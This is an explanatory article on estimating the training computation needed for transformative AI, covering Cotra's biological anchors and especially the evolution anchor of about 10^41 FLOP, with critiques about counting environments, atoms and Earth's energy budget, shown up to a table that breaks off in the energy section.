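# How much computation transformative AI needs: estimates from natural selection and from meta-learning

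## What is being estimated and how the two approaches are related

Transformative AI is AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. To forecast when it might arrive, forecasters often begin by estimating how much computation it would take to train. When they first tried, there was no such system to measure, so they estimated how much computation it had taken to produce human intelligence. One estimate, about 10^41 arithmetic operations, is the total computation of every animal nervous system since the first neurons. Competing estimates are based on the idea that engineers need not repeat all of that computation. By training a model to learn, they might get evolution's most valuable product, the ability to learn new things quickly, with less computation.

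Both approaches appear in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Older forecasts, such as those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, were based on when a computer as powerful as the brain would become available or cheap. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that such forecasts underestimate the effort of finding the program to run on that computer. Machine learning makes it possible to count this effort, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, as Joseph Carlsmith explains in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

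### Units and terms

Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). In each operation, a computer adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The totals are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^41 is three orders of magnitude (a thousand times) more than 10^38. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

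A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which correspond loosely to the synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in a brain. Training sets these parameters. In gradient descent, the standard method, the training program runs the network on an example of a task, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Training repeats this for a very large number of examples, so it takes far more computation than using the finished model once.

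Computers can run a model much faster than a person thinks, so clock time is a poor measure of its experience. Cotra therefore measures experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much experience as a person does in one second. People read three or four words of ordinary prose a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. The research group Epoch AI, in its 2022 guide to Cotra's report, repeats her example of a model that performs a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain and reads three or four thousand words a second. This model performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain does per second.

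### The question

Open Philanthropy had used the term "transformative AI" since 2016, when Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by the size of the transition it would bring about. The definition doesn't specify whether the software is one program or many, or whether it resembles a human mind. Cotra made the definition more exact by tying it to economic growth, so that transformative AI would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

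No one can estimate how much computation it would take to train that either, so she narrowed it again, to a transformative model, a single trained model that would bring about the change if many copies of it were at work. She pictured a virtual human that could do whatever a person can do in a remote job, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought this would be enough, though perhaps slightly more than necessary. A real transformative model might be better than people at some things and lack some of their other abilities.

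Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out the details. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation, so every figure below describes 2020 and would be lower today. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but Astral Codex Ten gives the actual rate as about 200 per cent, a tripling. This underestimate is the main reason her central date for transformative AI, around 2050, now looks late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that compute-based forecasts have since moved to the 2030s.

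### From the brain to the model

Four of Cotra's six estimates start from the rate at which a human brain computes, and the other two use it less directly. Her central figure for that rate is about 10^15 FLOP/s, based on Carlsmith's investigation for Open Philanthropy.

The simplest argument for it multiplies the number of synapses in a brain, between 10^14 and 10^15, by the roughly one signal each passes per second and the one to ten FLOP it might take to imitate each signal. The result is about 10^15 FLOP per second. A good deal of computation may also go on inside the nerve cells, but there are roughly a thousand times fewer cells than synapses, so it would dominate the total only if each cell needed more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse.

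Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. He counted what the brain's mechanisms do, scaled up from parts of the visual system whose function computers can already approximate, and used the physics of energy to set an upper limit. He concluded that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s might plausibly be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than one in ten. These figures estimate how much computation would suffice, rather than measure a quantity that the brain possesses, and he stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

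Measuring a brain's computation in FLOP requires a definition. Rohin Shah, in a summary posted beneath Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, describes the thought experiment she used. In it, evolution runs again with every nerve cell in every animal replaced by some number of arithmetic units, each performing one FLOP per second. The goal is to find how many units per cell it would take for human-level intelligence to appear on a similar timescale. The brain's rate is the combined rate of the units in a brain built with that many units per cell.

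Cotra then estimated that a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's figure. She got there by two adjustments that pull in opposite directions. The model does not need every ability that a brain has, which she judged to be worth one order of magnitude. Against that, human designs tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature, by perhaps two orders of magnitude. A camera, for instance, is bulkier than an eye and costs more energy to make, for a coarser picture. (The pattern has exceptions. Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do, though they are far more expensive to manufacture.)

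Shah points out that some correction of this sort is unavoidable. Without one, the same calculation would have given the same answer in 1980 as in 2020, ignoring forty years of research on algorithms. The size of the correction is a judgment, so Cotra widened the uncertainty around the model figure.

### Six hypotheses about training

The computation needed to train a model depends on how much experience the model needs, as well as on the computation needed to run it. Cotra set out six hypotheses for the amount of training computation, which she called biological anchors because each starts from a quantity in biology.

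Three of them differ only in the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change made a model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word of a text, the result is known immediately. In the strategy game StarCraft, it may take ten minutes, until one side has won. For an animal under natural selection, it takes years, until the animal has or has not reproduced. The longer the horizon, the more computation it takes to evaluate each change.

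| Hypothesis | What training would need | Median, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | The computation of one human brain from birth to age 32, raised to allow for less efficient methods | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain size, trained on episodes of one second to 17 minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome anchor | A model that computes as much as a brain but has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained on episodes of one year or more | 3 × 10^33 |
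| Medium horizon | A network of roughly brain size, trained on episodes of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | A network of roughly brain size, trained on episodes of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 |
| Evolution anchor | The computation of all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans | 10^41 |

All the episode lengths are in subjective time. "Roughly brain size" means the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second worked out above.

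The lifetime figure has the most complicated derivation. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by three orders of magnitude to 10^27, largely because existing models need much more experience than people do. She then nearly ruled out the lowest values, reasoning that some company would already have built a transformative model if one cost so little. This raised the median to 10^28.

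Each median comes from a very wide distribution. Cotra told Filan that her combined answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She also named the brain's FLOP/s as the most important input to get right. An error in it is counted roughly twice in the three horizon hypotheses, because a larger network takes more computation to run and has more parameters, which need more data to train.

### The premise behind the three evolutionary estimates

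The long-horizon hypothesis, the genome anchor and the evolution anchor share an assumption, though they look like quite different calculations. The assumption is that natural selection gave humans some mental ability that a transformative model would also need, and that engineers will not get that ability without training for it.

Cotra's leading candidate is sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to master something new. People are far more sample-efficient than gradient descent. A professional StarCraft player reaches that level after a few years of practice, while AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, took some 400,000 subjective years. This inefficiency may be tolerable in a fixed game, but a model that takes over a large share of human jobs, or carries out research with little human help, will keep encountering things that were not in its training data. Cotra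 argued that it would have to learn them about as fast as a person does.

Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to simply write a better learning algorithm, since gradient descent had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more sample-efficient. Her alternative was meta-learning, in which a simple algorithm trains a model to have a better learning procedure of its own. Gradient descent trains the model slowly, once, and the trained model then learns quickly by other means. Natural selection is a loose precedent, since in Cotra's account it shaped, over hundreds of millions of generations, brains that learn within a lifetime.

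Given these assumptions, the computation needed depends on how much engineers can improve on the efficiency of natural selection. Under the evolution anchor, their methods save very little computation compared with simulating the whole process from a primitive starting point, such as a randomly connected network of a few dozen nerve cells, and the total is 10^41 FLOP.

The long-horizon hypothesis assumes a more efficient search than natural selection. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's parameters at once, in a direction calculated to improve performance, and the number of training episodes grows with the number of parameters much as it does for existing models. The hypothesis takes only the length of an episode from evolution. Cotra reasoned that if natural selection needed a generation to favor a slightly better learner over a slightly worse one, then subjective months or years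 are the natural first guess for a model's episode length as well. This brings the estimate to 10^38.

The genome anchor lowers the estimate further. Natural selection searched among genomes rather than setting the brain's synapses one by one. Genomes are compact (the human one holds about 750 million bytes) but direct the growth of something much larger. If engineers could also confine the computationally intensive long episodes to about 750 million parameters, the estimate would fall to 3 × 10^33.

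The remaining hypotheses do not rely on this premise. Under the short- and medium-horizon hypotheses, a model can either transform the economy without this ability or acquire it from much briefer exercises. The lifetime anchor would hold most naturally if researchers could write down a newborn's learning procedure and so needed almost no computation to find it. Cotra told Filan that the genome anchor is conceptually halfway between writing down that procedure and redoing all of evolution's work to find it.

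This is also why the evolution anchor is at the top of the table. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) calls it a "soft upper bound". Natural selection produced human intelligence with that much computation and no foresight, so engineers whose methods are at least as efficient should not need more. The bound is soft because it holds only if the activity of nervous systems is a fair measure of the computation evolution used, and several critics deny that.

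### Whether meta-learning is cheap or expensive

Of the six hypotheses in Cotra's table, the one on which a brain-sized network must learn to learn over long episodes requires the second most computation. Someone who read only summaries of the report could think that meta-learning needs relatively little. For example, Karnofsky's guide for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, mentions in one footnote a hypothesis on which meta-learning reduces the computation needed for training, and another on which training takes as much computation as all animals in history. Elsewhere, it lists meta-learning among the reasons why transformative AI might come sooner than the report predicts.

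The comparisons don't contradict each other because they use different baselines. Long-horizon training, at 10^38 FLOP, takes a thousandth of the computation needed to repeat evolution, but about ten million times as much as training the same kind of network on short episodes, at 10^31 FLOP. Karnofsky may have had the genome anchor in mind, since Cotra described it as a two-step form of meta-learning. The genome anchor takes about one thirty-millionth of the computation of the evolution anchor, but about three hundred times as much as short-horizon training.

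The word "efficient" adds to the confusion because it describes the finished model, which can master a new skill from little experience. Training that model takes a lot of computation, because a single training example may be a whole attempt to learn something over subjective months, and training needs an enormous number of them. Cotra called the assumption of such long episodes a "naive" default and thought it might be too pessimistic in several ways. If a model can become a fast learner through short exercises, such as predicting the next word, most of the extra computation is unnecessary.

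## Adding up the computation of nervous systems since the first neurons

To estimate how much computation evolution used, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at any one moment, and then by the FLOP/s of a typical animal's nervous system. She wrote that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on the others, and that more research could easily improve her inputs. Revising the FLOP/s figure could change the answer by several orders of magnitude, while better data on dates and populations would barely change it.

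### Cotra's calculation

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumed that nervous systems are about as old as the animal kingdom. She took its age, about 600 million years, from TimeTree, an online database of when groups of organisms diverged. A year is about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so 600 million years is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

Cotra's typical animal is a nematode, a kind of roundworm. Most nematodes are about a millimetre long or less, and they live in soil and on the sea floor. Her source put their population between 10^20 and 10^22, and she used the middle value, 10^21. She assumed 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm, noting that *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a closely studied species, has about 7,500 synapses. That works out to between one and ten FLOP/s per synapse, the range used in the simplest estimate for the human brain.

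The rest is multiplication:

- 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s per worm = 10^25 FLOP/s
- 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra loosely describes the worm as representing humanity's "average ancestor". Living nematodes are our distant cousins, and most animals that ever lived have no human descendants. The sum covers all animals because natural selection acts on whole populations, so those that died out were also part of the search.

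Nematodes dominate the estimate of the computation it took to produce human intelligence because there are so many of them. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain performs as much computation as a hundred billion nematodes, but there are more than a hundred billion nematodes for every person. Cotra multiplied 7 × 10^9 people by 10^15 FLOP/s and got 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s for all of humanity, slightly less than her figure for nematodes.

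The human population has been this large only briefly, though, while Cotra assumed that tiny animals have been about as numerous as they are now for most of the history of animal life. In *How many neurons are there?* (2018), on Eukaryote Writes Blog, Georgia Ray took the number of people who have ever lived to be about 107 billion and assumed an average lifespan of 30 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, those people together would have performed about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total.

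Cotra's text is not quite consistent. She calculates the number of seconds from 600 million years, but a few lines later she calls the same period about a billion years. When she compares evolution with the training of AlphaStar, she puts our ancestors' computation at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25. The four possible combinations give totals between 6 × 10^40 and 3 × 10^41, so the discrepancies make little difference. A billion years at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s comes to very close to 10^41, so perhaps those two figures are left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

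They are small compared with the uncertainty Cotra built into the hypothesis. She gave her estimate a standard deviation of at least five orders of magnitude, and skewed the distribution towards lower values because researchers might need much less computation than evolution used.

### How far better data move the total

The total changes little across the plausible dates for the first nervous systems. Sponges have no neurons, so nervous systems may be somewhat younger than the first animals. Eukaryote Writes Blog gives two estimates of how many neurons have ever lived. The higher estimate starts the count 540 million years ago, at the Cambrian explosion, when several major groups of animals evolved in a short time. The lower starts 470 million years ago, with the first insects. Even 470 million years is about 1.5 × 10^16 seconds, which is more than Cotra's rounded figure. A billion years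 would be about 3 × 10^16 seconds and would triple her total.

The number of worms is harder to establish. Cotra took her range from Brian Tomasik's estimates in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*. For land, Tomasik multiplied the biologically productive area, about 10^14 square metres, by published densities of roughly 10^5 to 10^8 nematodes per square metre. He assumed that the sea holds a comparable number. The same page reproduces a table by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), who put the number of nematodes at 10^21, the figure Cotra chose.

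The most thorough count is of nematodes in surface soils. In *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther put the number at 4.4 × 10^20. They and many collaborators had gathered thousands of soil samples from every continent and used them to map nematode density worldwide. *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the samples, which vary enormously. The median is 44 worms per 100 grams of dry soil in hot deserts and 2,695 in tundra. The laboratories also used different extraction methods, some of which probably miss more worms than others.

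The samples come from the top 15 centimetres of soil, so the count leaves out deeper soil and the sea. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates from a survey of 128 studies that about 9 × 10^19 small animals live on the ocean floor, most of them nematodes. The two figures add up to about 5 × 10^20, half of Cotra's number. The true population is probably higher, because worms also live deeper in the soil, inside other animals and on plants.

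Cotra's sum also leaves out every other kind of animal, most obviously arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) used about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites to estimate that about 10^19 arthropods live in the world's soils. They think the true number could be half or twice that. About 95 per cent are mites or springtails, and springtails are tiny wingless relatives of insects.

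Ray's census includes a guess that a springtail has about 5,800 neurons. Tomasik had scaled this figure down from the fruit fly by body size, and no one had counted a springtail's neurons when the census appeared. If mites have about as many, and the remaining 5 per cent of soil arthropods have 100,000 each, like the fruit fly, soil arthropods have about 10^23 neurons in total. The worms in Cotra's estimate, at 302 neurons each, have 3 × 10^23. If an arthropod neuron computes about as much as a worm neuron, adding the arthropods raises the total computation by only about a third.

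A census of neurons on Eukaryote Writes Blog offers a more complete check because it covers many more kinds of animal, though it leaves out some large groups, such as earthworms and parasitic nematodes. Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisers whose discussions with Cotra led to her report, commissioned it. Ray estimated that between 10^23 and 10^24 neurons are alive today, mostly in nematodes, small land arthropods and fish, although some of the more detailed figures in the post add up to as many as 3 × 10^24. Humans have about 6 × 10^20, less than one per cent of the total.

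To cover the past as well, Ray counted neuron-years, where one neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. Ray got the lower estimate, about 10^32 neuron-years, by multiplying a low count of today's neurons by the 470 million years since insects evolved. The higher estimate, about 7 × 10^32, assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals, which earth scientists have reconstructed for the past 540 million years.

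We can convert these into FLOP using Cotra's figure for a worm. If 302 neurons perform 10^4 FLOP/s, each performs about 33. At that rate, all the neurons in Ray's history performed between 10^41 and 7 × 10^41 FLOP. The higher estimate, which lets the number of neurons vary over time, is only about seven times Cotra's total.

The weak point in this check is the rate of computation per neuron. A *C. elegans* neuron has about 25 synapses, while a human neuron has thousands and, on Cotra's figures, performs roughly 10^4 FLOP/s. Animals between these extremes could therefore account for a much larger share of the computation than of the neurons. Fish matter most, with between 4 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23 neurons today. Ray assumed that they have been about as abundant as they are now for some 360 million years. If their neurons performed as much computation as human ones, vertebrates would have performed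 between 5 × 10^42 and 2 × 10^43 FLOP, most of it in fish. The rate for fish is presumably lower, but even at a hundredth of the human rate, fish would have performed roughly as much computation as Cotra's worms.

The total also depends on how much detail a simulation needs. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives several estimates of the computation needed to simulate a single neuron. Extremely simple models take about 1,000 FLOP/s, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Using the simple model for every neuron in Cotra's worms would raise her total to 3 × 10^42 FLOP, and using Hodgkin–Huxley would raise it to about 4 × 10^45. The second figure is probably too high, because simulating the just under 10^11 neurons of a human brain with Hodgkin–Huxley would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, the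 top of the range that Carlsmith thought might plausibly be enough.

Each row of this table changes part of Cotra's calculation and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Total, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| 470 million to a billion years, without rounding | 1.5 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^41 |
| 5 × 10^20 nematodes, from counts in surface soil and on the ocean floor | 5 × 10^40 |
| 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes, the full range in Cotra's source | 10^40 to 10^42 |
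| Soil arthropods added, at the worm's rate per neuron | 1.3 × 10^41 |
| All neurons in Ray's history, at the worm's rate | 10^41 to 7 × 10^41 |
| Vertebrates added, at the human rate per neuron | 5 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 |
| A simple model of each worm neuron | 3 × 10^42 |
| A Hodgkin–Huxley model of each worm neuron | 4 × 10^45 |

A better count of worms would therefore do little to improve the estimate. It would help more to know how much computation it takes to match what a neuron does, and whether that amount is similar in a worm, a fish and a person.

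### Shulman and Bostrom's earlier estimate

Eight years before Cotra's report, Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation for a different purpose. Several writers had argued that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence before long because blind evolution had done so. One version of the argument relies on genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program, test them, keep the best and vary those again. According to this version, engineers with a fast enough computer could repeat what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom tried to calculate how fast the computer would have to be.

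In a genetic algorithm, testing candidates usually takes the most computation. Shulman and Bostrom reasoned that a test of intelligence would plausibly have to simulate how a brain develops, learns and thinks, so they counted the neurons that such a simulation would include. They multiplied 10^19 insects by the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly to get 10^24 neurons, then raised this tenfold to allow for crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. This gave 10^25 neurons alive at once, of which humans before agriculture accounted for fewer than 10^18.

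They deliberately chose a high figure, because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. The later census by Rosenberg and colleagues supports their estimate of the number of animals but suggests that the typical brain is much smaller than a fruit fly's, because nearly all soil arthropods are mites and springtails. With the neuron counts used above, the figure for land arthropods falls from 10^24 to about 10^23.

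Shulman and Bostrom considered a range of about 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s for simulating each neuron. A simple model needs 1,000 FLOP/s, and more abstract models, which represent whole groups of neurons at once, could reduce this by two or three orders of magnitude. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments could need three or four orders of magnitude more computation than the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

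Finally, they supposed that the computer had to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, so it would have to run a billion times faster than evolution did. They concluded that it would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating 10^25 neurons at that speed takes 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the published figure.

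These numbers are speeds, while Cotra's 10^41 is a total, so they can't be compared directly. A computer running at the published speeds for a year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds) would perform between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Correcting the lower end raises it to 3 × 10^41, just above Cotra's estimate.

| | Cotra | Shulman and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 3 × 10^23 | 10^25 |
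| FLOP/s per neuron | About 33 | 1 to 10^10 |
| Time simulated, in seconds | 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Total, in FLOP | 10^41 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 (corrected) |

Shulman and Bostrom's range is wide mostly because their estimates of the computation per neuron vary by ten orders of magnitude. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, as in the simple models, their inputs give about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, some 3,000 times Cotra's total. They count about 33 times as many neurons, because they assumed every insect has a fruit fly's brain and then added a generous allowance for other animals. They also assign each neuron about 30 times as much computation, because Cotra's figure for a worm depends on its synapses, and a worm has very few per neuron. The remaining factor of three comes from their longer period of evolution, which they acknowledged exceeds the time nervous systems have existed.

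Shulman and Bostrom then compared the speed they needed with that of the fastest computer of the time, Japan's K computer, which performed 10^16 FLOP/s. Ordinary computers had recently become ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. A century of this trend, commonly called Moore's law, would add 15 orders of magnitude and bring the equivalent of the K computer to 10^31 FLOP/s. They concluded that this would not be enough. In fact, it would just about reach the bottom of their published range, but it would fall three orders of magnitude short of the corrected figure and 13 short of the top. Using more hardware or running it for longer could add only a few orders of magnitude.

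Their conclusion applies only to a straightforward repetition of evolution. They thought a more efficient search might need far less computation, though they could not say how much less. They also left out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. For this calculation, they assumed that evolution on a planet like Earth does not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence.

Both calculations also depend on counting only nervous systems. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes a much larger estimate by a writer named Mahoney, who counted how often cells copy their DNA. Mahoney started with about 10^31 cells, most of them bacteria, each with about a million base pairs, the units of information in DNA. If each cell copies itself about every million seconds, life has copied some 10^48 base pairs over the past three billion years. Mahoney then added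 the operations cells perform to read their DNA and build proteins, which brought the total to about 10^50, a billion times Cotra's figure.

Shulman and Bostrom argued for leaving most of this out because computers run on electricity, so engineers do not have to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, even though much of evolution may have gone into producing them. Cotra was less sure that counting only nervous systems was enough. For early ancestors with very few neurons, she thought simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems, and she had not counted whatever came before true neurons. Partly for this reason, she left the median at 10^41 even though she expected engineers to improve on natural selection.

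## Deciding whether to count environments, bodies and energy

Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP covers only the activity of nervous systems. But which animals survive and reproduce depends on how they cope with their surroundings, so evolution also needed soil, weather, food and predators, and bodies to sense them and move among them. Several critics have argued that the total should include some or all of this. Their corrections range from almost nothing to nineteen orders of magnitude.

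The corrections differ so much partly because the critics confuse how much computation evolution performed with how much engineers would need to rerun it. Ahuja and Schmidt drew this distinction when they collected the criticisms. A rerun could take more computation than the original, because a computer would have to calculate physical processes that simply happen in nature, such as the flow of a river. It could also take less, because engineers could leave out much of the planet and skip periods when nothing relevant to intelligence happened.

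### Simulating a world for the animals

Jennifer Lin (2022), in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, argued that engineers could not rerun evolution by simulating brains alone. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the argument, they would also need an environment like Earth's over the course of evolution, and bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to it. (Lin also asked how engineers would specify the range of brain designs to search, a separate difficulty.) Given the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect building such an environment to delay engineers. Running it might take a significant share of the total computation, but Lin gave no figure.

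Including bodies may add more computation to the estimate than it seems to. When engineers design a robot's body and controller together, even a minor change to the body can make the controller useless, so they usually have to train a new controller for each body they try.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, made a similar objection. To train AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, a computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Similarly, what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so nobody can calculate the neuron's activity without also calculating what the animal senses. Sempere's example of a world that takes little computation to simulate was Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a landscape of blocks. It needs a machine that performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. For a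 more demanding world, Sempere pointed to a £1.2 billion weather-forecasting supercomputer, which performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and noted that simulating everything below the atmosphere would take additional computation.

Ahuja and Schmidt turned these speeds into totals, which Sempere had not done. They supposed that the machines ran for a billion years, which they rounded down to 10^16 seconds. The Minecraft machine would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. For the weather, they used Japan's Earth Simulator, which is older and slower than the supercomputer Sempere had in mind, and got 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Sempere's choice would give 6 × 10^32 FLOP.

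Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that the figure for the Earth Simulator is too high in one respect, because a simulation can run faster than the events it represents. That computer simulated a day of the atmosphere in about 25 minutes, using 4 × 10^16 FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of weather would take about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

All of these additions are negligible next to the computation done by nervous systems, which Cotra estimates at 10^25 FLOP per second, more than a hundred million times what the weather supercomputer performs. If these figures were accurate estimates of the computation needed to simulate a world, critics would have little reason to object to leaving out the environment.

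The comparisons with Minecraft and a weather model are fair only if 10^21 worms can share one machine. The Minecraft figure is for a single player's computer, which draws the landscape from one viewpoint and keeps track of what happens nearby. A weather model covers the whole planet but leaves out details as small as a worm's surroundings, such as the film of water between two grains of soil and the bacteria in it.

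We can see how much the sharing matters by adding more machines running Minecraft. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so if Cotra's worms were spread evenly, there would be about two million per square metre.

| One Minecraft machine for | Worms per machine | Total for the environment, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Earth | 10^21 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Each plot of 10 by 10 metres | 2 × 10^8 | 2.5 × 10^40 |
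| Each square metre | 2 × 10^6 | 2.5 × 10^42 |
| Each worm | 1 | 5 × 10^48 |

Simulating the environment with one machine for every plot of 10 by 10 metres would add a quarter to Cotra's total, while using one for every worm would multiply the total by 50 million. Some sharing of machines between worms is surely reasonable, since worms in the same soil experience the same temperature and moisture. A program could also use less computation for places where nothing lives. However, the plots could not be simulated independently, because air, water and animals move between them.

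The objection is much weaker for animals with large brains. A Minecraft machine performs 50 million times as many FLOP/s as one of Cotra's worms, but only 1/2,000 as many as a human brain. Even if every person had a separate simulated world of that quality, the worlds would add only about 0.05% to the computation needed for the brains.

Cotra considered the computation needed for environments in another part of her report. She understood that programs that played video games used roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and she didn't expect the computation for environments to grow faster than that for the models, so she added nothing for environments. If environments needed about as much computation as animals, her total would double, which is a small change to so uncertain an estimate. Sempere reports a similar view from Misha Yagudin, who thought that an extra 10 per cent would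 be within the model's precision, a factor of ten would be a mistake and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster.

Sempere proposed settling the matter by finding the least detailed world in which natural selection might still produce intelligence, then calculating how much computation it would take to run. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for such a world and gave up. They considered simulating only what human senses can perceive, but this would leave out microorganisms, which have influenced human evolution despite being invisible. They also considered a smaller planet or an isolated dome, but found no principled way to choose the size.

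They also came to doubt that the exercise was worthwhile. The evolution anchor is persuasive because it is based on something that happened. Using an invented world that takes less computation to simulate would replace that history with a guess about what might have been enough.

### Simulating every atom

Meandering Moose, a pseudonymous blogger, argues in *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* that it is a mistake to single out neurons. The blogger accepts counting only the brain for Cotra's lifetime anchor, which is an estimate based on the computation of one human brain as it grows up. There, the brain is what improves, and each signal between its neurons is comparable to a small step of training. Under natural selection, DNA is what improves. What an animal learns does not change its genes, and its thoughts affect the next generation only by helping it survive and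 reproduce. Its heart, its gut and the outside world affect the next generation in the same way.

Meandering Moose therefore proposed simulating everything at the level of molecules, allowing one operation per second for each atom:

- 10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment = 10^44 atoms
- 10^44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s per atom × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The blogger wrote 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, but these figures do not follow from these inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt give the total as 10^60 and attribute the difference to a typing error.

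The inputs are very rough. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of a million for other life and the environment is arbitrary. That factor gives the simulated matter a mass of about 7 × 10^17 kilograms, roughly a seventh of the mass of the atmosphere. One operation per atom per second is far too few, as Meandering Moose concedes, because each atom's behaviour depends on the atoms around it. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10^-15 seconds. At one operation per atom per step, the total would be 10^75 operations.

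Nobody expects to need this much computation. Meandering Moose wanted an upper bound that would hold even if engineers had to copy evolution in full, and saw little reason to believe they would ever reach it. The bound still matters to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between present models and the bound. Each order of magnitude gets 5 per cent if there are 20 of them, but 2.5 per cent if there are 40.

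The point about DNA gives good reason to doubt that neurons did all of evolution's computation, but it doesn't mean that every atom matters. The path of a single water molecule almost never determines which animals reproduce. A simulation could replace most of this detail with averages, as weather models do when they use the air's pressure and temperature instead of following its molecules. If DNA is what evolves, it seems more natural to count how often cells copy and read it, as Mahoney did to reach about 10^50 operations.

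### Using Earth's energy to set a ceiling

Another approach is to estimate how much computation the energy available on Earth could have powered. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil estimated that evolution performed at most about 10^45 FLOP.

The estimate starts from Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which is the least energy that a physical system can use to erase one bit of information. The limit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. At 300 kelvins, a little warmer than the average for Earth's surface, it comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of outer space, it is a hundred times lower. (A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the limit.)

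Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates almost exactly as much back into space. The balance between the two flows is therefore close to zero, although Ahuja and Schmidt describe the 4 × 10^24 joules as that balance. At 3 kelvins, this much energy would be enough to erase about 10^47 bits a year.

Erdil then reduced this number for four reasons, which Ahuja and Schmidt list with their sizes.

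| Reason for the deduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins instead of 3 | 2 |
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
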